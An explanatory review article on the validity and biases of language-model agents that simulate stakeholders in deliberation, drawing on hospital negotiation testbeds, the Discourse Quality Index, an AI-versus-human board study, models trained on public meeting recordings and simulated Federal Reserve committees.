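# AI-simulated stakeholders in policy and organisational deliberation: validity and bias

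## What a simulated stakeholder is, and what would make one valid

AI-simulated stakeholders are language models that play the parties to a decision. A designer gives each model a role, such as a hospital's finance chief or its vice-president of nursing, often writes down what that person wants, and lets the models argue in text until they agree, vote or run out of turns. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal to the time and money that real public deliberation takes, which limit how often and on what scale anyone can hold it. A simulated meeting takes little of either, and its designer can rerun it with one member changed. It is harder to tell whether the meeting resembles what the real people would say and decide, and the answer depends on what the simulation is for.

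### Language models and persona prompts

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely piece, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often.

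The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so before each turn the software must send it text containing everything it needs to know about its role, the hospital and what colleagues said earlier. A stakeholder agent is a model set up in this way to speak and decide as one party to a decision. The persona prompt is the part of the text that describes that party's role, background, interests and sometimes personal traits.

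A persona prompt changes the probabilities of the model's outputs without changing its training. Casting the model as head of nursing, for example, makes it more likely to produce text that defends nurses. Whatever the prompt leaves out comes from training. If the designer doesn't specify how much the head of nursing trusts the chief executive, the agent will still show some degree of trust, based on text about nurses and executives in general rather than on anyone at the hospital.

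### The St. Francis Hospital case

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a testbed for AI mediators built from six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, each of which usually takes students two to three hours. One of them, used here as an example, concerns St. Francis, a nonprofit hospital with 1,200 beds in a large Midwestern city. Tighter regulation, pressure from managed care and internal quarrels have strained its finances. The chief executive, G. Bennett, and the finance chief, C. Marshall, support a new Medical Management Model, led by Dr. M. Mason, which makes physicians responsible for medical services and gives them a new information system. A pilot in three units, including cardiology, went well, but extending the model to the whole hospital would require money and a major reorganisation. N. MacNamara, the vice-president of nursing,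 and Dr. A. Parker, a senior physician, have raised concerns. The five meet to settle four issues, and the board will step in if they don't reach consensus.

| Issue | Options |
|---|---|
| Expanding the Medical Management Model | A: extend it to all inpatient services this year. B: replace it with a joint physician–nurse model, which takes a year or more and may cause conflict. C: strengthen the nurses' role in it this year and expand next year. D: keep it as a limited demonstration. |
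| Who sets practice norms | A: administrators, by cost-efficiency and the standards of the payment system. B: physicians. C: a team of physicians, nurses and service representatives. |
| Who leads training | A: nurse managers. B: the finance chief and information-system staff. C: the medical chiefs. D: the chief executive decides and combines all aspects. |
| Budget priorities | A: information-system staff, a physician lead, operating-room equipment, a nurse discharge coordinator. B: nurses' pay and upgrades, a nurse co-lead, the discharge coordinator, the information system under nursing. C: a physician lead, a new operating room, information-system staff. D: a chief executive's fund, a physician lead, nurse upgrades, information-system staff. |

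Every agent receives the same background text, which describes the scenario, each participant, the issues and the options. Each also receives a private text with its role, its main goal, its opinions on each issue and a suggested strategy that it need not follow. The designers can also give the whole group a conflict mode (competing, avoiding or accommodating). The board appears only in a line of the background text, as a threat that none of the five agents can carry out because none of them plays the board.

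### Rankings and weights

The opinions are the assigned preferences, which the designer fixes before anyone speaks. In ProMediate they are rankings. The notation o₁,₂ > o₁,₃ > o₁,₁ means that, on the first topic, a party prefers the second option, then the third, then the first. An invented ranking for MacNamara on expanding the model might be B > C > D > A, where a joint physician–nurse model would be best, a stronger role for nurses within the present model would be acceptable, and an immediate rollout would be worst.

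The prompt states the ranking in prose and includes reasons. In another of the six cases, a dispute over drug policy at Williams Medical Center, a physician's first choice on consultation procedures is to keep the status quo. The second is voluntary consultation that the physician initiates, if the hospital has to send some political message. Mandatory consultation is third, described as an insult to any physician, and a separate line marks its strictest form as unacceptable. The agent therefore starts with arguments as well as a ranking, so if the point about insulting physicians appears in the transcript, it repeats the case writer's argument.

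*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), another testbed for AI mediators, gives each party 100 points to spread over the issues, along with a sentence or two on what it wants from each. These weights show how much each issue matters compared with the others, whereas a ranking only orders the options within one issue. Suppose Mason puts 45 points on expansion, 35 on practice norms and 10 each on training and budget, while MacNamara puts 20, 15, 25 and 40 on the same four. Suppose also that a first choice earns an issue's full points and a loss earns nothing. If Mason gets a first choice on expansion and norms, and MacNamara on training and budget, Mason collects 80 points and MacNamara 65. Meeting halfway on everything would give each of them 50, but rankings alone would not show that the trade is better.

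Weights also have a limitation, since they imply that a party will give up anything for enough of something else. Weights that sum to 100 cannot represent the Williams physician's refusal. Yun and colleagues partly address this by including in each party's private profile a fallback course of action in case the talks fail.

Validity depends a good deal on who supplied the numbers for a stakeholder's preferences. In ProMediate, they come from the writers of a teaching exercise. In SoCRATES, a language model, GPT-5.4, derived them from party profiles it had written after a web search on a real dispute; one such scenario reworks the long fight over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel hospital in New York under invented names. Gürcan, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs*, plan to have the stakeholders themselves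 compare criteria such as cost and environmental impact two at a time; their model then turns those comparisons into approximate weights. Jang and colleagues, in their basic set-up, assign no preferences. Their agents get a citizen's age, sex, region, education, occupation and a short life story, and the language model produces the opinion. The language model therefore makes the guess about a person that a designer makes when assigning preferences.

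### From the first turn to the final score

Once the texts are in place, the simulation needs a rule for who speaks next. Yun and colleagues use a fixed rotation. Jang and colleagues use six agents, who each speak once per round in random order for three rounds. ProMediate uses a more elaborate method from *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model cannot reliably predict the next speaker from the conversation alone. In the group chats it studied, about 95% of utterances were addressed to the whole group, with no next speaker named. GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly about 70% of the time when somebody had just addressed a particular person, and 12% of the time otherwise, which is no better than chance.

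Their alternative starts from each agent's reasons to speak. During the conversation, each agent generates short private notes, called thoughts, and rates how strongly it is motivated to voice them. The rating criteria came from interviews with 24 people about why they joined in or held back in group chats. ProMediate applies this approach at every turn. Each agent writes candidate thoughts of under 15 words, a model scores them on criteria such as relevance, usefulness and timing, and the highest-scoring thought becomes the next utterance.

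In a case like St. Francis, rotation gives MacNamara one turn in five whatever happens. Under motivation scoring, an agent whose concerns rate low may hardly speak at all. Neither rule lets a simulated chief executive cut a colleague short, as a real one can.

The software adds each utterance to a shared transcript, which every agent receives before each turn. An objection from Parker can therefore reach Marshall as text that makes some replies more likely than others. The software adds an agent's private thoughts only to that agent's own history.

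Designs differ in how they end a meeting and measure agreement. A SoCRATES meeting ends when every party signals agreement, when one walks away, or after 100 turns. Jang and colleagues stop after three rounds. Before the discussion and after each round, they privately ask each agent to choose between two positions, and they keep the answers out of the transcript. Instead of taking a vote, ProMediate uses another language model as a judge. The judge infers each speaker's attitude on each issue and scores how far every pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1. Five parties make ten pairs, so four issues give forty scores to average. The judge rates agreement on five dimensions: shared goals, common understanding, acceptance of terms, cooperative tone and a similar way of deciding. Only acceptance of terms concerns what the hospital would actually do, so the average can rise when the agents become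 friendlier, even if no option wins.

The wording of the designer's prompt also affects the result. ProMediate's prompt describes every agent as willing to compromise and look for middle ground, and allows it to adjust its persona as it goes. The SoCRATES prompt gives each party the goal of getting the best possible outcome for itself. Yun and colleagues also ran every candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept only those that ended in impasse all three times. This is sensible in a test of mediators, who should get no credit for disputes that settle on their own, but it means that nobody can use the collection to estimate how often such disputes settle.

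Gürcan and colleagues use arithmetic where other simulations use generated speech. Each role in their model is a function. Expert evaluators assess a proposal, disseminators pass the assessments through a network, positioning agents weigh them and take sides, and decision-makers compute whether to accept, reject or revise. One stakeholder may hold several roles, so Marshall could both estimate the costs and share in the decision, and the board could be a decision-maker with an actual choice to make. Because each step follows a stated rule, an analyst can trace the result back to its inputs. So far the model is a design that they have not compared with real deliberations.

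### What people use simulations for

The same St. Francis transcript could serve five purposes, and its user would be claiming something different about the world each time.

Rehearsal and training require the weakest claim about simulated stakeholders, which is only that practising with them helps. A newly appointed head of nursing could argue against four agents before facing four colleagues. Similar exercises already exist for human players. *Budget turmoil inside a hospital*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, has confidential instructions for a chief operating officer, a chief of medical staff, a vice-president of nursing, a financial officer and the heads of two staff organisations. No one treats the settlement a class reaches as a prediction of what a real hospital would do.

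Argument surfacing means using the simulation to raise reasons and objections for people to consider, without claiming how many people hold them. Suppose the Parker agent objects that physicians will resist norms written by administrators. The committee can judge that objection on its merits, whatever produced it. Anyone who treats the list of objections as complete, or as what the hospital's physicians think, is making a larger claim. Jang and colleagues regard argument surfacing as the more promising use but could not test it directly, because the benchmarks available to them record people's opinions, not their arguments.

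Some planners need numbers from a simulated stakeholder, such as the weight for each criterion in a scoring model that compares budget options. A planner who uses a simulated nursing director's weights is claiming that the real director, asked in the same way, would give roughly the same ones. Mistakes are hard to spot because people who read the final table of scores don't see a transcript that they could check for implausible answers.

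A forecast of a decision is a claim about a particular event, for instance that St. Francis will choose option C on the first issue. It has the advantage that the actual decision can prove it wrong, but it implies nothing about whether C is wise.

Replacing consultation with simulated stakeholders requires the strongest assumptions. It assumes that the simulation represents absent people's views accurately and that there is no need to ask them. The second assumption concerns what people are owed, and critics object to it even when they accept that the simulation is accurate.

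### Five tests of validity

The least demanding test is whether people who read the transcript think it sounds natural. ProMediate's conversations did well when students rated them. A simulation that failed this test would be unsuitable for almost any use, but passing is weak evidence of validity, because readers who have never met the five executives can only judge whether the conversation sounds like executives in general.

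Fidelity to role means that an agent keeps behaving like the person its prompt describes. Yun and colleagues tested one trait, emotional reactivity, which they set at four levels between 0 and 1. Crowdworkers compared pairs of conversations and picked the party that seemed more reactive. Their choice matched the setting 87% of the time with the best of seven models and 70% with the weakest. Guessing would give 50%, so the setting did affect how reactive the agents seemed. For St. Francis, a test would also need to check whether the MacNamara agent still defends nurses' interests late in the meeting, and whether the five agents keep different priorities, which is called role differentiation. Even an agent that follows its prompt perfectly will misrepresent nursing directors if the designer has misjudged what they care about.

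A simulation has population representation if its participants hold opinions in the same proportions as the people they stand for, with the same differences between subgroups, such as younger and older members. This test cannot be applied to a panel with one agent per role, because a single agent has no distribution of opinions. To claim anything about the hospital's nurses as a group, a designer would need many nurse agents and a survey of real nurses to compare them with. If 55% of the nurses favoured option C and 95% of the agents did, the simulation would identify the majority view correctly but greatly understate the disagreement among nurses. This loss of variety is called homogenisation.

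A simulation of deliberation should also show interaction-driven change, meaning that agents change their positions because of what others said. Jang and colleagues treat this and representation as the two basic conditions for any simulation meant to stand in for a public. A change in position is poor evidence of interaction on its own, because an agent may shift merely through generating more text. One control is a sealed monologue, in which each agent sees only its own earlier turns. If the sealed agents end up where the debating agents did, the change cannot be attributed to the debate. A simpler control asks the same question again without any discussion. A third, mechanical averaging, uses a fixed formula to move the agents' scores towards their mean, to test whether discussion adds anything beyond convergence. Jang and colleagues found that lively, courteous transcripts can hide a lack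 of interaction.

The hardest test is whether the simulation matches real outcomes. This needs a real decision, agents that start with the information the real participants had, and a model whose training text did not include the result. It also needs repetition, because a match can happen by chance. A random pick gets any one four-option St. Francis issue right a quarter of the time, although agreement on a whole package would be striking because the options combine into 192 possible packages (4 × 3 × 4 × 4).

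Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the less demanding ones. Rehearsal needs only a plausible opponent who stays in role, while supplying weights requires accuracy about the people concerned and may involve no discussion at all. For a long run of similar decisions, it is fair to argue that the mechanism is irrelevant as long as the predictions come true. But a simulation in which interaction has no effect cannot show what would happen if a union representative joined the meeting or if the budget came first on the agenda.

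### Good deliberation and accurate deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons and may change their positions because of them. Jang and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging simulated deliberation. A simulation meets the normative standard if the discussion is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. It meets the descriptive standard if the discussion resembles how the people being simulated really deliberate, closely enough for its lessons to apply to them.

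Accuracy and good deliberation can conflict. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) examined a British House of Commons debate on women's issues held on 27 February 1998, and found no attempt at compromise in any of the 56 speeches in which a member made a demand. A simulation of that debate in which members sought common ground would be better deliberation but less accurate. Similarly, if St. Francis's physicians habitually talk over its nurses, an accurate simulation has to include that. A mediator in training might want the accurate version, while a committee looking for arguments might prefer the civil one.

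### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues devised the best-known normative measure, the Discourse Quality Index. They took its principles from Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect is persuaded by argument, without coercion, to accept its consequences. Coders read each speech and code only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. Each speech that contains a demand receives codes in seven categories.

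Take an invented speech by MacNamara at St. Francis. Mason has proposed extending the model to all inpatient services this year, on the ground that delay costs money. MacNamara has so far argued for replacing it with a joint physician–nurse model, and now says:

> Dr. Mason's plan is good, and the point about cost is fair. But if we go to every ward this year, nurses will have no part in planning discharges. Patients will go home without follow-up, many will be back within weeks, and the saving will be gone. We should give nurses a formal role in the model this year and expand the model next year.

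| Category | Scale | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody stopped MacNamara from speaking. |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | One complete chain links the rollout to the lost saving. A 3 needs two complete justifications. |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 0 | The speech appeals to particular groups, nurses and patients, and makes no explicit appeal to the common good. |
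| Respect for groups to be helped | 0–2 | 1 | It has nothing negative about nurses and no explicit praise. |
| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 2 | It calls Mason's plan good. |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | It takes up the point about cost and values it. |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | It offers a compromise that fits the agenda. |

In the original scheme, the content code records what kind of appeal the speaker made, so the zero is less harsh than it looks for a speech about patients' welfare. A speech that mentions both a group and the common good gets both codes, so a sentence on what is best for the hospital's whole community would have added a 2.

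Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues point out in *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) that no official rule combines the seven codes into one grade. They had language models code 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament, rescaled each code to run from 1 to 4 with the formula 1 + 3 × (code − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), and averaged the results. Applied to MacNamara's speech, this gives 4, 3, 1, 2.5, 4, 4 and 4, a mean of 3.2. Participation raises this mean because agents that take turns in software cannot interrupt one another, so they always get full marks for it. Without participation, the mean is 3.1. Researchers often change the category for this reason. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of online chat, replaces participation with conversational engagement. Jang and colleagues drop it and add reciprocity, which records whether a turn responds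 to a specific earlier point.

The quality of reasons is the part of the index a board would most want to know about, and it is among the hardest to score consistently. When two of the index's creators coded the Commons debate, they agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements, but that figure includes categories on which the speeches hardly varied. On level of justification they agreed on 73%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck and reaches 1 when coders always agree, was 0.62. Two of Jang's co-authors, coding simulated debates on an adapted scale, reached a kappa of only 0.19 on justification, against 0.64 on respect. A model judge can also favour its own kind of writing. GPT-6-sol scored the justifications in debates between its own agents at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies averaged 1.95.

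By design, the index codes only speech that contains a demand, so a clarifying question, such as what a discharge coordinator would cost, gets no code, however useful it was. Although the index is a normative instrument, it can also be used descriptively if someone codes a real meeting and its simulation on the same scales. The difference between the two sets of scores then measures the simulation's error, even if the simulation scores higher than the real board.

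Habermas also required authenticity, meaning that speakers do not deceive others about their intentions. Steenbergen and colleagues omitted it because no coder can observe a politician's true preferences. A stakeholder agent's assigned preferences are at least recorded, so a coder could compare each speech with them. The coder would quickly find concealment in SoCRATES, where the prompt tells agents to pursue their interests without stating their priorities outright. An agent with 40 points on the budget that talks mostly about patient safety is following its instructions, and it would still receive full credit for its reasons on the index.

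## Simulated meetings beside real boards and committees

Researchers compare simulated meetings with real ones mainly by asking people or models to rate the transcripts, or by checking the simulated decisions against a real committee's. Ratings are easier to collect because they don't require a record of a real meeting, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence of how any particular board behaves.

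### Ratings of naturalness

Liu and colleagues, who built the testbed that includes the St. Francis case, had 60 master's students in computer science rate the naturalness of 200 simulated negotiations, with three students rating each one. The average was 4.35 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant mostly natural and 5 completely natural. In a smaller round, twelve student volunteers gave 60 conversations an average rating of 4.18.

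The students knew that an AI had produced the conversations, and they had no human negotiations to compare them with. A score of 5 meant "indistinguishable from human conversation", but the students didn't have to tell the two apart. Transcripts of people doing the same Harvard exercises would have given the 4.35 a reference point. If those had scored 3.9, for instance, the simulated parties would have been more fluent than real ones. The choice of model also matters. Liu and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 4 to play the parties because they found its conversation the most natural.

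The students also rated how well each conversation reflected its assigned conflict mode, and the average was 3.87. This is a good score, because 4 meant that the mode was clear and well integrated, while 5 meant it was so strong that the conversation felt one-dimensional.

The conflict mode also strongly affected how much the agents came to agree. Liu and colleagues measured the rise in agreement as the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Without a mediator, it was 18.7 percentage points among accommodating agents, 17.5 among avoiding agents, 11.4 among agents with no assigned mode and 6.8 among competing agents. Each figure averages 30 conversations, five for each of the six cases. The cases and assigned preferences were the same throughout, so the 12-point gap between accommodating and competing groups comes from the mode in the prompt. Adding either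 of two AI mediators changed the rise by about four points at most.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Students rejected 11% of the attitudes the model judge had extracted from the speeches, but when they compared two passages from the same conversation to decide which showed more agreement, they chose the same one as the judge 91% of the time.

To predict whether the St. Francis executives would reach a deal, a user of this set-up would therefore first have to decide how combative they are, and that decision would determine much of the answer. The set-up also gives the whole group the same mode, whereas in a real hospital the head of nursing might compete while the chief executive avoids the subject.

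### One AI board and six human boards

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School set up six boards of human executives and one board of language-model agents to compare them. They gave all seven boards the same agenda and business case and transcribed the meetings. The article on the experiment, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, describes the AI board as a multi-agent simulation that followed standard board protocol and kept a structured memory of the discussion.

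Independent experts and AI assessors judged every board on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decision was to implement, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness and inclusiveness, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. The human boards also assessed themselves. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), a column for company directors that includes interviews with the two lead researchers, reports that the AI board did better in almost every way. The assessors wrote that the human boards kept returning to options without settling on a strategy, rarely turned strategy into concrete targets and made little use of the papers they received beforehand. The AI board reached clear resolutions with contingencies and next steps, cited figures from the documents and reconciled discrepancies between them. Its weakness was the informal, interpersonal and cultural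 side of governance, including building trust and showing empathy.

All eight criteria measure how good a meeting is. The same results suggest that the AI board did not closely resemble the human one, because the human executives lost focus and overlooked data. A manager who rehearsed a proposal with AI directors who had all absorbed the papers would be poorly prepared for human directors who had not. The AI board's interpersonal weakness may also matter more for resemblance than it did for the scores. At St. Francis, for example, N. MacNamara's response to a compromise could depend on whether the nurses trust Dr. Mason after years of quarrels, and agents that handle trust badly would miss this.

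Some of the advantage may come from the format. The agents cannot interrupt one another or skip reading the papers, which helps with participation, fairness and use of facts. The human experts reached similar verdicts, so a model judge's bias towards its own kind of writing cannot explain the whole result.

A single run of the AI board doesn't show how much its performance would vary between runs. If all seven boards were equally good and chance decided the ranking, the AI board would still come first one time in seven. The eight criteria add less evidence than they seem to, because the assessors applied them all to the same meeting, and one clear decision could raise several scores at once. The size and consistency of the AI board's advantage make luck an unlikely explanation, but the result applies to one system on one business case. Running the AI board another twenty times would show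 how much its performance varies, and would cost much less than assembling a seventh group of executives.

The researchers recommend using AI boards to simulate discussions, stress-test options and reveal blind spots. They do not expect them to replace human boards. The experiment supports these uses fairly well, because an objection can be useful even if a typical director would not raise it.

### Models trained on recordings of public meetings

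A model given only a persona prompt has to fill in a board member's habits from general text. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) instead trained models on what particular officials had said in public. They collected Zoom recordings of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the school board of Albemarle County in Virginia, and Waipā District Council in New Zealand. Ordinary automatic transcripts label people only as "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", so their software identified each speaker by the name on the video tile Zoom had highlighted. This let it track each person across meetings. The recordings yielded 122 transcripts with about 1.7 million words.

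They then fine-tuned three openly available models, continuing the models' training on this smaller body of text. GPT-5 wrote a profile of each speaker from the speaker's 25 longest speeches. It also labelled every utterance with one or more action tags for what the speaker is doing, such as asking a question, expressing concern, deferring to an expert or calling a vote. Each institution has its own set of tags. The school board's includes one for a member who has been persuaded, and the court's includes one for a judge who interrupts.

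The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real speech that it has not seen. If a text has N pieces and the model gives the i-th piece a probability pᵢ on the basis of what came before, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Fine-tuning with tags reduced average perplexity by 67%, from 20.37 to 6.64.

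Merrill and Srivastava also trained two kinds of classifier on the real speakers. One tests whether an utterance sounds like a given person. The other identifies the speaker from everyone in the group, which is harder because a phrase that any councillor might use isn't enough to identify one of them.

| Model | Perplexity | Passes as the intended speaker | Classifier picks the right speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
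| Persona prompt only | 20.37 | 29% | 23% |
| Persona prompt and tags | 14.37 | 32% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned, no tags | 10.31 | 57% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned with tags | 6.64 | 64% | 45% |

Part of the 67% probably comes from information in the tags. GPT-5 chose each tag after reading the utterance that the model then had to predict, so a tag for calling a vote, for example, reveals a good deal about the words that follow. Tags alone lowered perplexity by 29%, even in models that had never trained on them. Fine-tuning without tags lowered it by 49%, which is a better estimate of what the models learned from the recordings.

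The classifier results suggest that persona prompts alone produce weak imitations of particular people. Even after fine-tuning, the stricter classifier picked the right speaker less than half the time, although it was also unreliable on real speech, with success rates from 25% to 81% among actual school board members. The two rates for fine-tuned models rose to 89% and 61% when Merrill and Srivastava shortened the prompts by removing statistics on each speaker's habits, such as how often the person asks questions. All these figures measure style, so a model could copy a member's phrasing exactly and still vote differently from that member.

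For the human test, Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers a real excerpt and a simulated one side by side, each four utterances long, and asked which was human. The workers were right 45.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a better design than rating naturalness alone because the workers could compare the simulated excerpt with a real one.

The rate varied by model, however. Workers identified the real excerpt 60% of the time against the GPT model, 42% against Qwen and 36% against Llama. Indistinguishable excerpts would have produced a rate of about 50%, but workers mistook Llama's simulation for the human conversation nearly two times out of three. One possible reason is that the real excerpts were transcribed automatically, and transcription errors can make real speech look odd. The workers also had no particular knowledge of the Albemarle board. A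 colleague of its members, given an hour of transcript instead of four utterances, would have had a much better chance.

Simulating whole meetings exposed problems that simulating four utterances could not. The agents spoke in a fixed order and saw only about the last 750 words, so they could lose track of anything said more than a few minutes earlier. Without the time in their prompts, the Llama and Qwen agents often stalled on the first agenda item. Adding it raised the share of agenda topics covered from 71% to 94% for Llama and from 81% to 99% for Qwen. The share of items on which nearly all agents voted rose only from 28% to 41%, although every item on the school board and council agendas called for a vote. This measure counts how many agents voted, not which side won, so it cannot show whether the simulated boards decided as the real ones would have.

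The published excerpts contain behaviour that the INSEAD and Wharton assessors would have marked down. In the simulated Waipā meeting, the agent playing the councillor Ange Holt invites a motion to endorse an insurance strategy, then admits to not having read two pages of the report in detail. In the simulated school board meeting, members ask a series of questions about infections and staffing, and most get no answer before the chair moves on. This may be partly because the simulation had no superintendent or staff to reply. But the excerpts also suggest that training on real meetings can reproduce some of the human failings that a polished AI board leaves out.

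### Simulated Federal Reserve committees

The closest comparisons with real decisions concern the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main short-term interest rate in the United States. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. Its decisions suit this kind of test because each is a number announced on a known date, and much of the information members had beforehand is public.

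*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presented an early five-stage simulation and reported high accuracy. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) put MiniFed's accuracy at 75% on the 2018 meetings. Its own system used three member agents, each representing a type of policymaker derived by grouping past members, and matched 15 of the 16 decisions of 2023 and 2024 (93.75%).

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents received the probabilities of a rise or a cut implied by traders' bets on interest rates two days before the meeting, when traders often have a good idea of the outcome. The agents also received the policymakers' own published projections of future rates. The most informative comparison would be with a forecaster who always picks the outcome that market prices imply is most likely. Hou and colleagues compared their system with a linear regression that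 was right 31% of the time and a statistical classifier that was right 62.5% of the time. Predicting no change at every meeting would have beaten the regression, as it would have been right nine times out of 16, or 56%.

Their scoring also penalises realistic disagreement. One measure, agent accuracy, counts an agent's vote as correct only if it matches the committee's decision. An agent that accurately reproduced a member's dissenting vote would lower the score.

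*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) is the most thorough test, simulating 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. Each agent represented one of a meeting's voting members and had that member's biography, known policy leanings and recent public statements. The agents also received economic data as it stood at the time and the rate and statement from the previous meeting. Each agent first recommended a rate privately. The chair then opened the meeting, the members discussed the economy and stated the rates they favoured, and the chair proposed a rate for the vote. If a majority dissented, the committee's median preference became the rate instead.

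Errors in the table are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The voting formula starts from the same private recommendations as the full simulation but leaves out the discussion. The Taylor rule calculates an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Right direction, all 218 | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Right direction, those 74 |
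|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with discussion | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Predicting no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The simulation is clearly more accurate than the simple rules, especially at meetings where the rate changed, but the formula does about as well without any discussion. In a separate comparison, combining the private opinions gave an average error of 8.0 basis points, against 8.3 with the full meeting. The accuracy therefore comes mainly from the agents' first recommendations, and matching the committee's decisions closely is not evidence that the simulated discussion resembles the real one.

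Discussion did increase agreement. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed either the round on the economy or the chair's opening, dissent rose by roughly 40%. They conclude that deliberation produces consensus, not better forecasts. This is right for the simulated committee, but the rule for changing beliefs builds in some of the convergence. Each agent holds a preferred rate with a degree of uncertainty, and treats a colleague's argument as a noisy signal. It then averages its old belief and the signal, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose an agent favours 4.00%, a colleague's argument points to 4.50%, and the noise in the argument is 25 basis points. If the agent is 50% confident, the model sets its uncertainty at 25 basis points and it moves to 4.25%. If it is 80% confident, its uncertainty is 6.25 basis points and it moves only to about 4.03%. In neither case can it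 move away from the colleague's view, as an irritated committee member might. The frequency of dissent is not independent evidence either, because Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissenting to match the historical rate of roughly 4 to 8% of votes.

#### Memory and new meetings

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about past interest-rate decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o, the model behind their agents, to recall each decision without any economic data, it gave the correct rate change for 97% of the meetings. Hou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and report, as a further comparison, that their system scored perfectly on the 2018 meetings. That score is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the model may have recalled the decisions.

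Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that their own simulation doesn't depend on this memory. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. In March 2020, for example, the Federal Reserve cut the rate to 0.125% in an emergency, while the simulated rate fell only to 0.78%. The average error was also similar before and after the model's training data ended in October 2023, at 8.2 basis points for the 196 earlier meetings and 9.1 for the 22 later ones.

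This is good evidence that the agents were not just repeating remembered answers, but weaker evidence that they can forecast. Over those last 22 meetings the rate fell by 1.75 percentage points and never rose. Predicting no change each time would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points (175 ÷ 22), slightly better than the simulation. The no-change forecast would have missed every cut, so it is not a better guide to policy. But the simulation's large advantage in average error over the whole period disappears at the meetings it could not have memorised.

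The strongest test is a forecast made before the meeting, but there have been few so far. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* recounts that Sinclair ran an early version of the simulation hours before the committee met in July 2025. The agents settled on 4.42%, inside the range of 4.25 to 4.5% that the real committee left unchanged. The first version of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2025), gives 4.38% for the voting formula, which is also in that range. The first two recorded forecasts, both in 2026, predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the committee held the rate both times. A corrected version of the software gets both right, but only in hindsight. In July 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair began publicly committing to each forecast in the week before the meeting.

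The simulation also tends to underestimate unusual decisions. In 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised the rate by 75 basis points at a time, the simulated committee chose smaller steps. Its average error over the 2022–2023 rises was 22.6 basis points, nearly three times its overall average. A hospital would face a similar difficulty in forecasting a rare decision, such as closing a department, because past habits are least informative about such decisions.

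#### Testing changes to the committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair use the simulated committee mainly to test what happens when they change something about it. In one experiment, inflation stays high while employment falls, and they replace four of the twelve members. The committee raises the rate by 43 basis points over four meetings when the replacements are historical members who favoured higher rates, and cuts it by 124 when they are historical members who favoured lower rates. Changing the chair has almost no effect.

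No real committee has met twice with the same data and different members, so nobody can check these results directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair offer an indirect check. At the first meeting, the two sets of replacements differed by 37 basis points on average, which is within the range historians have reconstructed for disagreements inside the committee in the 1970s. The large final gap comes from ordinary differences that add up from one meeting to the next. This makes the result plausible and fits the finding that the initial opinions mostly determine the outcome.

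An experiment on political pressure relies more on the untested parts of the model. When a president secretly persuades the chair to propose a rate 100 basis points lower, almost all the other members dissent, and the final rate barely changes. The voting rule makes this likely, since agents dissent when a proposal is too far from their own preference, and the median replaces a failed proposal. Kazinnik and Sinclair calibrated that rule to ordinary meetings with few dissents. The historical match cannot show whether real members would publicly defeat their own chair, which depends on loyalty and reputation.

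### Checking a simulated hospital meeting

A hospital could use the design of the Federal Reserve studies. Before a real meeting, it would ask each participant privately which option they preferred and how strongly. It would then give the agents the same papers, run the simulation many times and compare the results with the actual decision. The simulation would need to predict the decision better than two simpler methods, which are assuming that nothing will change and counting the private preferences. If it did no better than the count, the hospital would have no reason to believe that the simulated discussion improved the forecast.

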